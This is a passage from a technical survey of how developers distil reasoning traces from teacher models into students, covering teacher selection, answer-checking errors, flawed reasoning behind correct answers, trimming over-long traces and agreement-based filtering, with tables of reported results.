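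That does not mean variety is good in itself. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, sampled from 15 teachers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0 and computed each trace's gradient, the change that training on the trace would make to the student's parameters. As the temperature rose, the gradients pointed in more varied directions, a sign of diversity, but they also grew larger, which the researchers associate with worse data. In one test, they used an untrained student as its own teacher. Its traces had the highest diversity score of any teacher's because they were close to random, and the student trained on them was right 4% of the time.

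### Answers per question

The best controlled evidence on repeated sampling comes from OpenThoughts, where Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on the steps of a data pipeline. For each version of a step, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. Three were in mathematics (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), three in programming (CodeElo, CodeForces and LiveCodeBench) and two in science (GPQA Diamond and JEEBench). The researchers then carried a winning version forward to the next step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers except in the experiments that tested teachers.

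One experiment compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while holding the total at 31,600 examples, so 16 answers left room for only about 1,975 questions. On science data with exact duplicate questions removed, the student models averaged 35.0 with one answer, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with sixteen. With duplicates left in, they averaged 35.5, 35.8 and 35.7. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.5, so most of these differences could be noise. Results for code were similarly close. For mathematics, four answers did best and sixteen came second.

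Replacing most of the questions with more answers to the remaining ones did not measurably hurt the students' performance. This is useful because good questions are scarce, while additional answers are easy to sample. It is partly why Guha and colleagues used sixteen answers per question in their final set of 1.2 million examples.

They found no benefit from filtering the answers, so they left that final set unfiltered. If the teacher misunderstood a question, the student could therefore see the same error up to sixteen times.

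Answer filtering removes those errors but skews the data towards easy questions. If the teacher tries each question 16 times, a question it solves nine times in ten yields about 14 correct traces, and one it solves one time in ten yields one or two. Keeping every correct trace therefore gives the first question nine times the weight of the second. Keeping one correct trace per question removes the skew but leaves less data.

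Developers can also select among extra samples by criteria other than correctness. Yan and colleagues favoured traces with many sentences to which the teacher assigned much higher probability than the student did. At temperature 1.0, 50,000 traces chosen this way gave AIME scores of 85.0 and 79.2, slightly above those from 100,000 random traces. But the method would also favour sentences expressing a firm teacher misconception that the student does not share. It could therefore increase the misconception's share of the data, and the student's overall score might not reflect this.

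### Which teacher

Guha and colleagues chose QwQ-32B after comparing three teachers with the same sampling settings. The student averaged 44.2 across the eight benchmarks when QwQ-32B wrote the mathematics solutions, 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1, and 30.6 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. For programming solutions, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0, in the same order. Yet R1 was the stronger model by most measures, outscoring QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench.

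Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* that Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.9 on AIME 2024, slightly above QwQ-32B's 77.9. The teachers' own scores therefore did not predict how well the student would do. One possible reason is that QwQ-32B and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which may make QwQ-32B's solutions easier to imitate, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it used only one student.

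Verified answers from different teachers can produce students of different quality. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares verified answers to the same 1.89 million questions from three teachers, AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, by training a student on each set. The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers did best on every benchmark, scoring 84.3 on AIME 2024 and 72.2 on AIME 2025. It also learned to write longer answers to harder problems. AM-Thinking-v1's traces varied more in length and had lower perplexity, meaning they were easier for a language model to predict. Something other than the correctness of the final answers must explain the difference between students, but the comparison does not isolate which property of the traces matters.

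Training a student on every candidate's data is expensive, so Panigrahi and colleagues proposed a score that needs only a small sample from each teacher. They split the sample *D* by question into *C* parts and compute

$$\text{GRACE}(D)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\hat\Sigma(D_{-i})^{-1}\,\Sigma(D_i)\right)$$

Here Σ(*D<sub>i</sub>*) is a matrix that records the size and direction of the student's gradients on part *i*, and Σ̂(*D*<sub>−*i*</sub>) records which directions are common in the other parts. The inverse gives a large gradient the most weight when it points in a direction that is rare in the other parts. A low score indicates a good teacher, whose traces produce student gradients in broadly consistent directions.

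Across 15 teachers and two sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between GRACE's score and the accuracy of the distilled students reached 86%. Students of the teacher that GRACE picked were up to 7.4% more accurate than students of the teacher that performed best itself. GRACE needs no answer key, which makes it easier to apply, but its score therefore doesn't depend directly on whether the traces are correct. A teacher that made the same mistake on every question of a certain type could still look consistent.

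### One teacher or several

Pooling several teachers' data is one option if no single teacher is best for every student. *Merge-of-Thought Distillation* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 problems from each of two mathematics collections, BOBA and S1K. Four teachers (QwQ, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote 16 answers per problem at temperature 0.6. For each problem, the researchers picked one correct answer at random from each teacher, and they left the problem out of a teacher's data set if that teacher had no correct answer. They trained students of three sizes on each teacher's data set separately and on all four pooled.

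The table shows the mean of the AIME 2024 and 2025 scores. The fourth column averages the scores of the four single-teacher students, which is roughly what a developer would get by picking a teacher at random.

| Student and problems | Before training | Best single teacher | Average single teacher | Four pooled | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BOBA | 71.5 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
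| Qwen3-8B, S1K | 71.5 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, BOBA | 74.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, S1K | 74.6 | 76.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, BOBA | 75.8 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, S1K | 75.8 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 79.2 |

Pooling beat the best single teacher only for the smallest student. For the two larger students it did worse than the best teacher every time, and for the largest it was no better than an average teacher. Shen and colleagues guess that a larger student learns mainly from the teachers closest to it and that the others add noise. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the pooled data included DeepSeek-R1's traces, and training on those alone left every student worse than before training.

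The paper's own method, shown in the last column, trains a separate copy of the student on each teacher's data for 50 steps, averages the copies' parameters, and repeats this five times. Averaging is meant to keep what the copies have in common and reduce the effect of individual teachers' quirks. This method scored highest in every row, but it used 1,000 training steps in total, against 250 for each of the other students, and each score comes from the best checkpoint.

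Pooling looks even worse when some teachers are weak. In *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLLM, an existing method that adds a separate loss term for each teacher's explanation, and found that students got worse as the number of teachers increased. In the main experiment, four teachers wrote explanations for multiple-choice questions in four subjects, and the students had 77, 248 and 783 million parameters. Averaged over the subjects, these students scored 42.4, 52.8 and 62.5 respectively with TinyLLM, and 41.5, 54.2 and 62.8 with a standard single-teacher method. Fine-tuning on the correct options without explanations gave 43.5, 53.1 and 63.2.

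Jin and colleagues blame conflict between the teachers, but teacher errors are also a likely cause. One teacher, the biomedical model BioMistral-7B, was right on 73% of the biomedical questions and 23% of the riddles, but the pooled data included its explanations for both. They got better results by choosing one explanation for each question. A router, a small model that picks a teacher from the wording of the question, raised the three students' averages to 45.7, 56.6 and 67.2. When another language model merged all the explanations into one, the averages were only 42.0, 53.4 and 63.3.

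Conflicts over style are harder to remove than conflicts over answers. If two teachers give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, and an answer key can be used to identify it. But if they reach the same answer in different ways, the answer filter keeps both traces, and the student is trained to imitate both. Suppose one teacher always writes "Wait" and checks its work after a doubtful step, while the other carries on. A student that sees equal numbers of each will learn to check about half the time. This does no harm if the student can tell from the preceding text which teacher's style it is following, but a small student may not be able to, and could start a solution in one style and finish it in the other.

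Yun and colleagues give an example of how much style can matter. They compared three ways of combining traces for 817 mathematics questions, first with one teacher (QwQ-32B at temperatures of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and then with three different teachers. Curation selects the best complete trace, while integration uses GPT-5 mini to merge complete traces into one. In their own method, CoRD, the teachers write a solution together, with each proposing a next step. A scoring model estimates how probable the known correct answer is after each proposed step, and the four most promising partial solutions advance to the next round.

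| Method | Right answers in the data, one teacher | Right answers, three teachers | AIME 2025, one teacher | AIME 2025, three teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curation | 77.4% | 84.8% | 62.7 | 62.1 |
| Integration | 88.6% | 91.2% | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| CoRD | 90.0% | 93.1% | 64.4 | 70.2 |

The AIME scores are for a 32-billion-parameter student that scored 53.8 before training. Curation with three teachers produced more correct data than with one, but the resulting student was no better. Integration produced mostly correct data but badly hurt the student's performance, because GPT-5 mini compressed the long traces into short ones and the student stopped working through problems at length. Only CoRD clearly benefited from using different teachers, and it did so for all three student sizes on both years of AIME. However, its scoring model is given the correct answer, so it may score a step that assumes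 the answer without saying so above one that derives it.

### Whether a teacher can be too strong

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to avoid the strongest teacher. The researchers trained students of various sizes on solutions to problems from MATH, a standard collection of 7,500 training questions. One comparison used teachers of similar size that wrote either short or long reasoning. The other used a teacher with 3 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

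| Student | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that students of up to about 3 billion parameters learn better from short, simple solutions. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning length than for teacher size, since only the smallest student clearly did worse with a larger teacher. They suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long reasoning than a general model of the same size. Mixing one part long reasoning with four parts short raised the 3-billion-parameter student's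 score to 45.9.

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments with the original code and data, and also measured the students' scores before training. In most cases training had made the students worse, so the experiments were mainly comparing how much harm each kind of training did. The data also contained only questions that both teachers had solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard questions. Mixing had appeared to help because the mixed run updated the student's parameters a tenth as often as the other runs. Once the researchers matched the number of updates, training on the large teacher's data alone did as well as mixing or better.

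The researchers then ran a new test on 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, chosen because the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher contributed every question it solved. If small students struggle with strong teachers, the weaker teacher should do better with the smallest students, and its lead should shrink or reverse as the students get larger. When the teachers differed in size, this pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped. When they differed in reasoning length, it appeared in only 2 of 10. The researchers do not deny that the effect exists, but they found it least often for long reasoning, where Li and colleagues had found it most clearly.

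The stronger teacher produced better students when it solved many more of the training questions. In Dyck Languages, a task about closing brackets in the right order, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training questions and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by an average of 18.5 points. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained both sets of students only on the questions that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.25 points. The stronger teacher helped mainly by supplying more correct examples rather than better explanations. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the gap between the two teachers' students was under half a point even when the training questions weren't restricted to those both had solved.

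Most of these results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, but repeating four of the tasks with three random seeds did not change the conclusions. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially. They suggest, as a rough guide, that a teacher's advantage becomes decisive when it supplies about 1.3 times as many correct examples, but this figure comes from only two tasks.

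## Keeping only traces with the correct final answer

In those experiments, a program checked which of the teachers' examples were correct. Answer filtering depends on such programs, which sometimes grade an answer incorrectly.

### Extracting and matching the answer

For a mathematics question, the developer usually tells the teacher to put its final answer in a box so that a program can extract it and compare it with the answer key. Most filters also check the trace's form. The filter in *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, keeps a trace only if it has a marker that closes the reasoning, a boxed answer that matches the key, and no passage that occurs three or more times. Requiring the marker and the box excludes unfinished traces, and the repetition check excludes traces stuck in a loop.

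Checkers often compare the teacher's final answer with the key in stages, from strict to loose. Xin (2026) tested a three-stage checker in *Where the Verifier Fails*. The first stage looks for identical strings, the second accepts two numbers that differ by no more than 0.01%, and the third uses computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. If the key gives 1/2 and the teacher writes 0.5, the answer fails the first stage and passes the second. If the key gives *x*² + *x* and the teacher writes *x*(*x* + 1), only the third stage can match them.

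For a programming question, the checker runs the teacher's code against a set of tests. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) follows the usual rule of giving credit only to code that passes every test.

### When the checker is wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* reports a checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on a 500-question test and accepted no wrong ones, so φ was about 0.90 and ψ was 0. In another audit it describes, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The usual cause was a difference in language, formatting or notation. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model gave the ten correct integers but put them in two boxes, and two of the three rule-based checkers rejected the answer.

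Xin measured how much this depends on the checker. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the rewritten answers. The last two figures come from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify. Under its default LaTeX setting, 93% of the failures came from spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after the expression. Real traces contain these variations at different rates, so the figures do not estimate how much of a teacher's correct work a checker would discard.

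A checker that rejects correct traces because of their formatting can penalize some teachers more than others. A teacher that always ended its answers with a full stop could lose nearly all its correct traces under one checker and none under another, and it could look weaker than a less accurate teacher with different habits. Random rejections would do little harm, since the developer could draw more samples.

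Xin also found that a rule in the three-stage checker lets through wrong answers that are very close to the key, such as 10,001 for 10,000, a difference of 0.01%. The checker accepted all 206 off-by-one answers to questions whose key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. AIME answers never exceed 999, so testing the checker on AIME problems would not reveal this fault.

A wrong answer key does more damage, because sound traces fail and only traces with the same wrong answer pass. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of loading cycles, and the key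 used 10 million although 1 million is equally standard.

Repeated sampling increases the share of kept traces that match a wrong key. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, the teacher happens to match a wrong key 3% of the time, and it solves questions with right keys 70% of the time. With one sample per question, about 0.2% of the kept traces match a wrong key. With 16 samples and one kept trace per question, this rises to 2%, because the teacher gets 16 chances to match each wrong key, while the share of questions with right keys that have a kept trace only rises from 70% to nearly 100%.

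Tests for code tend to err by accepting incorrect solutions, the opposite of the usual error in mathematics checkers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that giving HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9%. In another experiment, an automated attacker looked for incorrect patches that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. A teacher that is not trying to cheat will get incorrect patches past the tests less often. Adding tests written by a language model can cause correct solutions to be rejected. In one such attempt, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

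### The skew towards easy questions

Even a perfect checker changes the mixture of questions. If the teacher solves 95% of 1,000 easy questions and 20% of 1,000 hard ones, with one trace per question, the filtered data contains 950 easy questions and 200 hard ones.

| Sampling and selection | Easy traces kept | Hard traces kept | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per question | 950 | 200 | 17% |
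| 16 samples, keep every correct trace | 15,200 | 3,200 | 17% |
| 16 samples, keep one correct trace per question | 1,000 | 972 | 49% |

Keeping one correct trace per question nearly restores the original balance of questions, because 16 attempts at a question with a 20% success rate all fail only about 3% of the time.

The correction works less well when difficulty is uneven. If the teacher solves 500 of the hard questions 39% of the time and the other 500 only 1% of the time, the average is still 20%, but 16 samples yield a correct trace for all of the first group and only about 74 of the second. Hard questions then make up 36% of the data, and most of the hardest ones are missing. The failure rates that Deng and colleagues measured show that real question sets are uneven in this way, and their pipeline drops any question that none of the 16 samples solves.

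Tiwari and colleagues found a use for the traces that answer filtering discards. Training a teacher by reinforcement learning produces many graded attempts at each training question. They fine-tuned the student in the ordinary way on questions the teacher had always solved. For questions it had solved only sometimes, they paired a correct trace with an incorrect one and trained the student to prefer the correct one. Their students did about as well on average as students trained on newly sampled correct traces from the finished teacher. Questions the teacher had never solved still provided no training data.

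### Why flawed reasoning collects on hard questions

The traces that extra sampling recovers from hard questions are also the ones most likely to be false positives. If a teacher solves a question soundly in a share *s* of its attempts and reaches the answer by luck in a share *l*, the filter keeps both kinds, and the flawed share of what it keeps is

$$\frac{l}{s+l}$$

If 15% of attempts at a hard question are sound and 5% are lucky, a quarter of the kept traces are flawed. On an easy question with 94% sound and 1% lucky attempts, about 1% are flawed. As questions get harder, the sound share falls towards zero, but the lucky share may not fall as fast, because luck depends largely on how many answers are plausible. If the sound share fell to 2% while the lucky share stayed at 5%, about 71% of the kept traces would be flawed.

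Correcting the skew therefore increases the share of flawed traces. With these rates for the 2,000 questions above, 5% of the traces kept from a single round of sampling are flawed. Drawing sixteen samples per question and keeping one with the correct answer raises that to 13%, because the data then contain nearly five times as many traces from hard questions. Choosing the kept trace at random does not help, because a quarter of the correct-answer traces for each hard question are flawed, however many there are.

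Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested the pattern with a program that can check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems about chains of quantities, using only valid solutions that needed up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, the model was almost always right and its traces were almost always valid. On problems that needed 23 operations, it was right 58% of the time, and 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which sometimes still gives the correct answer because two quantities happen to have the same value. Lucky answers are unusually likely in this setting because there are only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The hardest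 problems were also longer than any in training, so the result doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

Human checks of solutions to ordinary mathematics problems gave similar results. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step, ignoring small slips that did not affect the answer. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning (false positives) was higher on harder benchmarks. On AIME, models specialised in mathematics had fewer false positives than general ones, and a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had fewer than Llama-3.1-70B. In one Llama-3.1-70B solution, each step describes a calculation, such as deriving or simplifying a formula, without carrying it out, and the trace then ends with the correct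 number.

The gap between the two ways of counting remained even with up to 256 samples, and it was especially wide when a question counted as solved if any sample matched the answer key. A developer who samples until a trace passes the filter applies the same lenient rule. None of the models in the study wrote the long reasoning traces that developers now distil.

### The forms that false positives take

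In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators found six kinds of false positives among the solutions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards only for correct answers.

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
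| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the best case | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

Memorized answers may explain many of the miracle steps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of false positive. Many distillation problems are public contest questions, so a teacher may have seen their answers in training. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation, and a model might also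 narrow down the answer from cues in the question.

With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the same model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems. The figure fell to 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, also had to find the reasoning sound. For more than half of the problems that an answer filter would have counted as solved, the 1,024 samples contained no trace that the judge accepted. These figures are approximate, since the judge had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.90 against human labels.

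### How common they are

Mang and colleagues also measured the false positive rates of stronger models on a challenge set of 32 questions. The rates were 4 in 29 for GPT-5, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 in 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini, where the second number is presumably how many questions the model answered correctly. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary training questions because the set includes only questions that the 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. This selection favors questions that are easy to get right by luck. The samples are also small (the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 6% to 31%), and all four models date from 2025.

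Measurements published in 2026 differ widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored traces from three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of four language models to look for defects in AIME 2026 solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model. Yeadon and colleagues combined the work of physicists with a debate between language models to label physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

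| Source | Correct-answer traces | What counted as a flaw | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Science, mathematics and general knowledge | An automatic reasoning score below 0.8 | 50–69%, depending on the model |
| Wang, Singh and colleagues | 1,536 on AIME 2026 | Any defect that the panel rated minor or worse | 33% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 on physics | Any false step | 16% |
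| Yeadon and colleagues | The same 154 | A failure in the argument for the answer | 1.3% |

The rows differ in their models and questions, but also in how they define a flaw, and the last two rows show how much the definition matters. Of the 24 physics traces with a false step, 8 had it in a line of thought that was later repaired or abandoned, 7 in a side remark, and 7 in a calculation that could be somewhat off without changing the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument. In one of them, the question asked whether a resonance frequency rises or falls when a player puts a mute on a violin's bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which is also correct for the frequency.

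*ReasoningFlow* (2026) likewise finds that most of the errors in long traces play no part in deriving the final answer. For some models, this was much more common on a multiple-choice science test than on AIME.

For a strong recent teacher answering questions with open-ended answers, the best estimate is that reasoning errors are fairly common and seriously invalid arguments are rare. This estimate rests on a small sample, and 2 in 154 is compatible with a rate between about 0.4% and 4.6%. The physics solutions were also numbered steps written on request, which are tidier than the long traces that developers use for training. The panel's AIME results are closer to that case. It found an average of 0.17 defects that it rated fatal per correct trace and 2.31 per wrong trace, but no one has checked its severity ratings against human judgment.

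The student still trains on false steps that the teacher later abandoned, though those followed by a correction may also teach it to correct itself.

### Text after the answer

The filter also keeps traces that have no error in the reasoning supporting the answer but continue too long after establishing it. Such a trace can spend hundreds more tokens on checks, doubts and other methods. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether this extra text hurts the student.

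The researchers took 4,780 correct-answer traces from two teachers, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. A third model, Qwen3.5-27B, edited the traces and could only delete text, not write any. It marked the sentences after the point where the reasoning already supported the answer, and the researchers removed them, leaving the earlier reasoning and the final answer unchanged.

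To see whether the editor had found a real boundary, they measured the probability that a separate model assigned to the final answer after each sentence of a trace. This probability rose steadily through the part the editor kept and fell through the part it removed.

The researchers then trained students on the traces before and after cutting. They also trained a small model on one teacher's traces to predict where the editor would cut, and always used it to cut the other teacher's traces. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

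| Student | Teacher | Uncut traces | Cut by the editor | Cut by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen | 36.3 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek | 41.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen | 81.4 | 83.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 81.3 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

Cutting helped the weaker student by about nine points and roughly halved the length of its answers. The gain for the stronger student is much less certain. With the Qwen teacher's traces, its score fell slightly on MATH500 and barely changed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. All of its improvement came from AMC23, where each question is worth 2.5 points, so the rise from 62.5 to 70.0 amounts to about three questions.

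Shorter traces alone do not explain the gain. As a control, the researchers cut the same average amount of text from the DeepSeek traces at random points, and the Llama student's score fell from 41.1 with uncut traces to 29.0. But random cuts also remove steps that the answer depends on, so the control shows that badly placed cuts do harm, but not how much of the benefit from well-placed cuts comes from length. He and colleagues say that separating the two would take further experiments.

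They call the removed text harmful because students did better without it, not because the editor can identify harmful text in a given trace. Their main comparison is also between students trained on different versions of the data, with no score for the student before training. Li and colleagues' smallest students did worse after training on long reasoning than on short, so part of the nine-point difference may come from avoiding harm to the student rather than improving it.

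## Filtering by agreement between models and by model judges

Questions collected from users or written by a model often have no answer key, so developers must rely on models to tell good traces from bad. They can sample one teacher many times and keep the traces that reach its most common answer, keep only the answers that several teachers share, or ask a judge to grade each trace.

Counting votes requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For code, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) treated two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the same test inputs. Four models each wrote programs for 164 exercises. On the 147 exercises where all four agreed, the shared solution passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the most common solution on the other 17. Proofs and essays have no short answer to compare, so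 only a judge can filter them.

Like answer filtering, consensus filtering does not check the reasoning. In the car example, it keeps teacher B's trace with the arbitrary subtraction because that trace reaches 40, the same answer as teacher A's sound traces.

### Three teachers and a tempting wrong answer

Suppose three teachers attempt a question independently, and each is right with probability *q*. A teacher that gets the question wrong gives the same tempting answer 80% of the time, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other teacher gives. All three are right with probability *q*³, and all three give the tempting answer with probability (0.8(1 − *q*))³. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is therefore

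$$e = \frac{(0.8(1-q))^3}{q^3 + (0.8(1-q))^3}$$

| | Easy question, *q* = 0.9 | Hard question, *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that are wrong | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that at least two teachers agree | 99% | 81% |
| Wrong answers among those | 1.8% | 73% |
| Chance that all three agree | 73% | 20% |
| Wrong answers among those | 0.07% | 87% |

Agreement removes almost every error on the easy question. On the hard question, each teacher gives the tempting answer 56% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, so the teachers agree on the tempting answer more often. Requiring all three to agree makes this worse, because it keeps 9% of the right traces and 25% of the wrong ones, so φ is 0.09 and ψ is 0.25. With these numbers, unanimity does more harm than good on any question where *q* is below about 0.42.

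The damage is easy to miss in the average error rate. In a set of 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, 22% of single answers are wrong, but only 5.7% of unanimous answers are. Nearly all the remaining errors are on hard questions, where the student would train on about six wrong traces for each right one.

Adding more votes does not solve the problem, because a larger vote only picks the most common answer more reliably. With many votes, the result is almost always right if *q* is above 0.44 and almost always wrong if it is below. The same applies to repeated samples from one teacher with a misconception. Using different teachers helps if their tempting wrong answers differ. In the extreme case where no two teachers share a tempting wrong answer, every unanimous answer to the hard question is right, though only 2.7% of attempts produce one.

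### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the example above, two wrong teachers agree 64% of the time, so it is realistic for questions like these to assume that a wrong teacher gives the tempting answer 80% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

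Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for developers, who are likely to build a panel from the most accurate models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones.

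A more recent test gave a higher figure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

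Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong for a developer without an answer key. The vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points above their average of 0.746, and without a key the developer wouldn't know which model was best. The vote also gave two models that scored below 0.6 as much weight as the best models. Some of the shared failures came from the questions themselves, which voting cannot fix. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include.

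Judges share errors too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each decided whether a claim was true. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

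This is ψ for a filter that keeps a trace only when two judges accept it. Suppose the judges accept 10% and 5% of wrong traces. If their errors were independent, the filter would keep 0.5% of wrong traces. With a correlation of 0.3, it would keep 2.5%, so the weaker judge would reject only half of the wrong traces that the stronger one accepts.

The researchers tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on claims, half of which were false. On three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. The figure was below 3% on a set of simple factual statements. The models answered without written reasoning, so judges that reason first may do better.

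Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. The researchers measured this with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, switching from same-family to cross-family pairs cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because about half of the shared error comes from the formula's first term, *p*₁*p*₂, which depends only on how accurate the two models are.

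Gorbett and colleagues also propose a partial check that needs no labels. The developer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses shared errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

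### What agreement can detect

Liu views consensus more favourably. The main panel in *LLMs as a Jury* had four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), and each solved every problem once without seeing the others' work.

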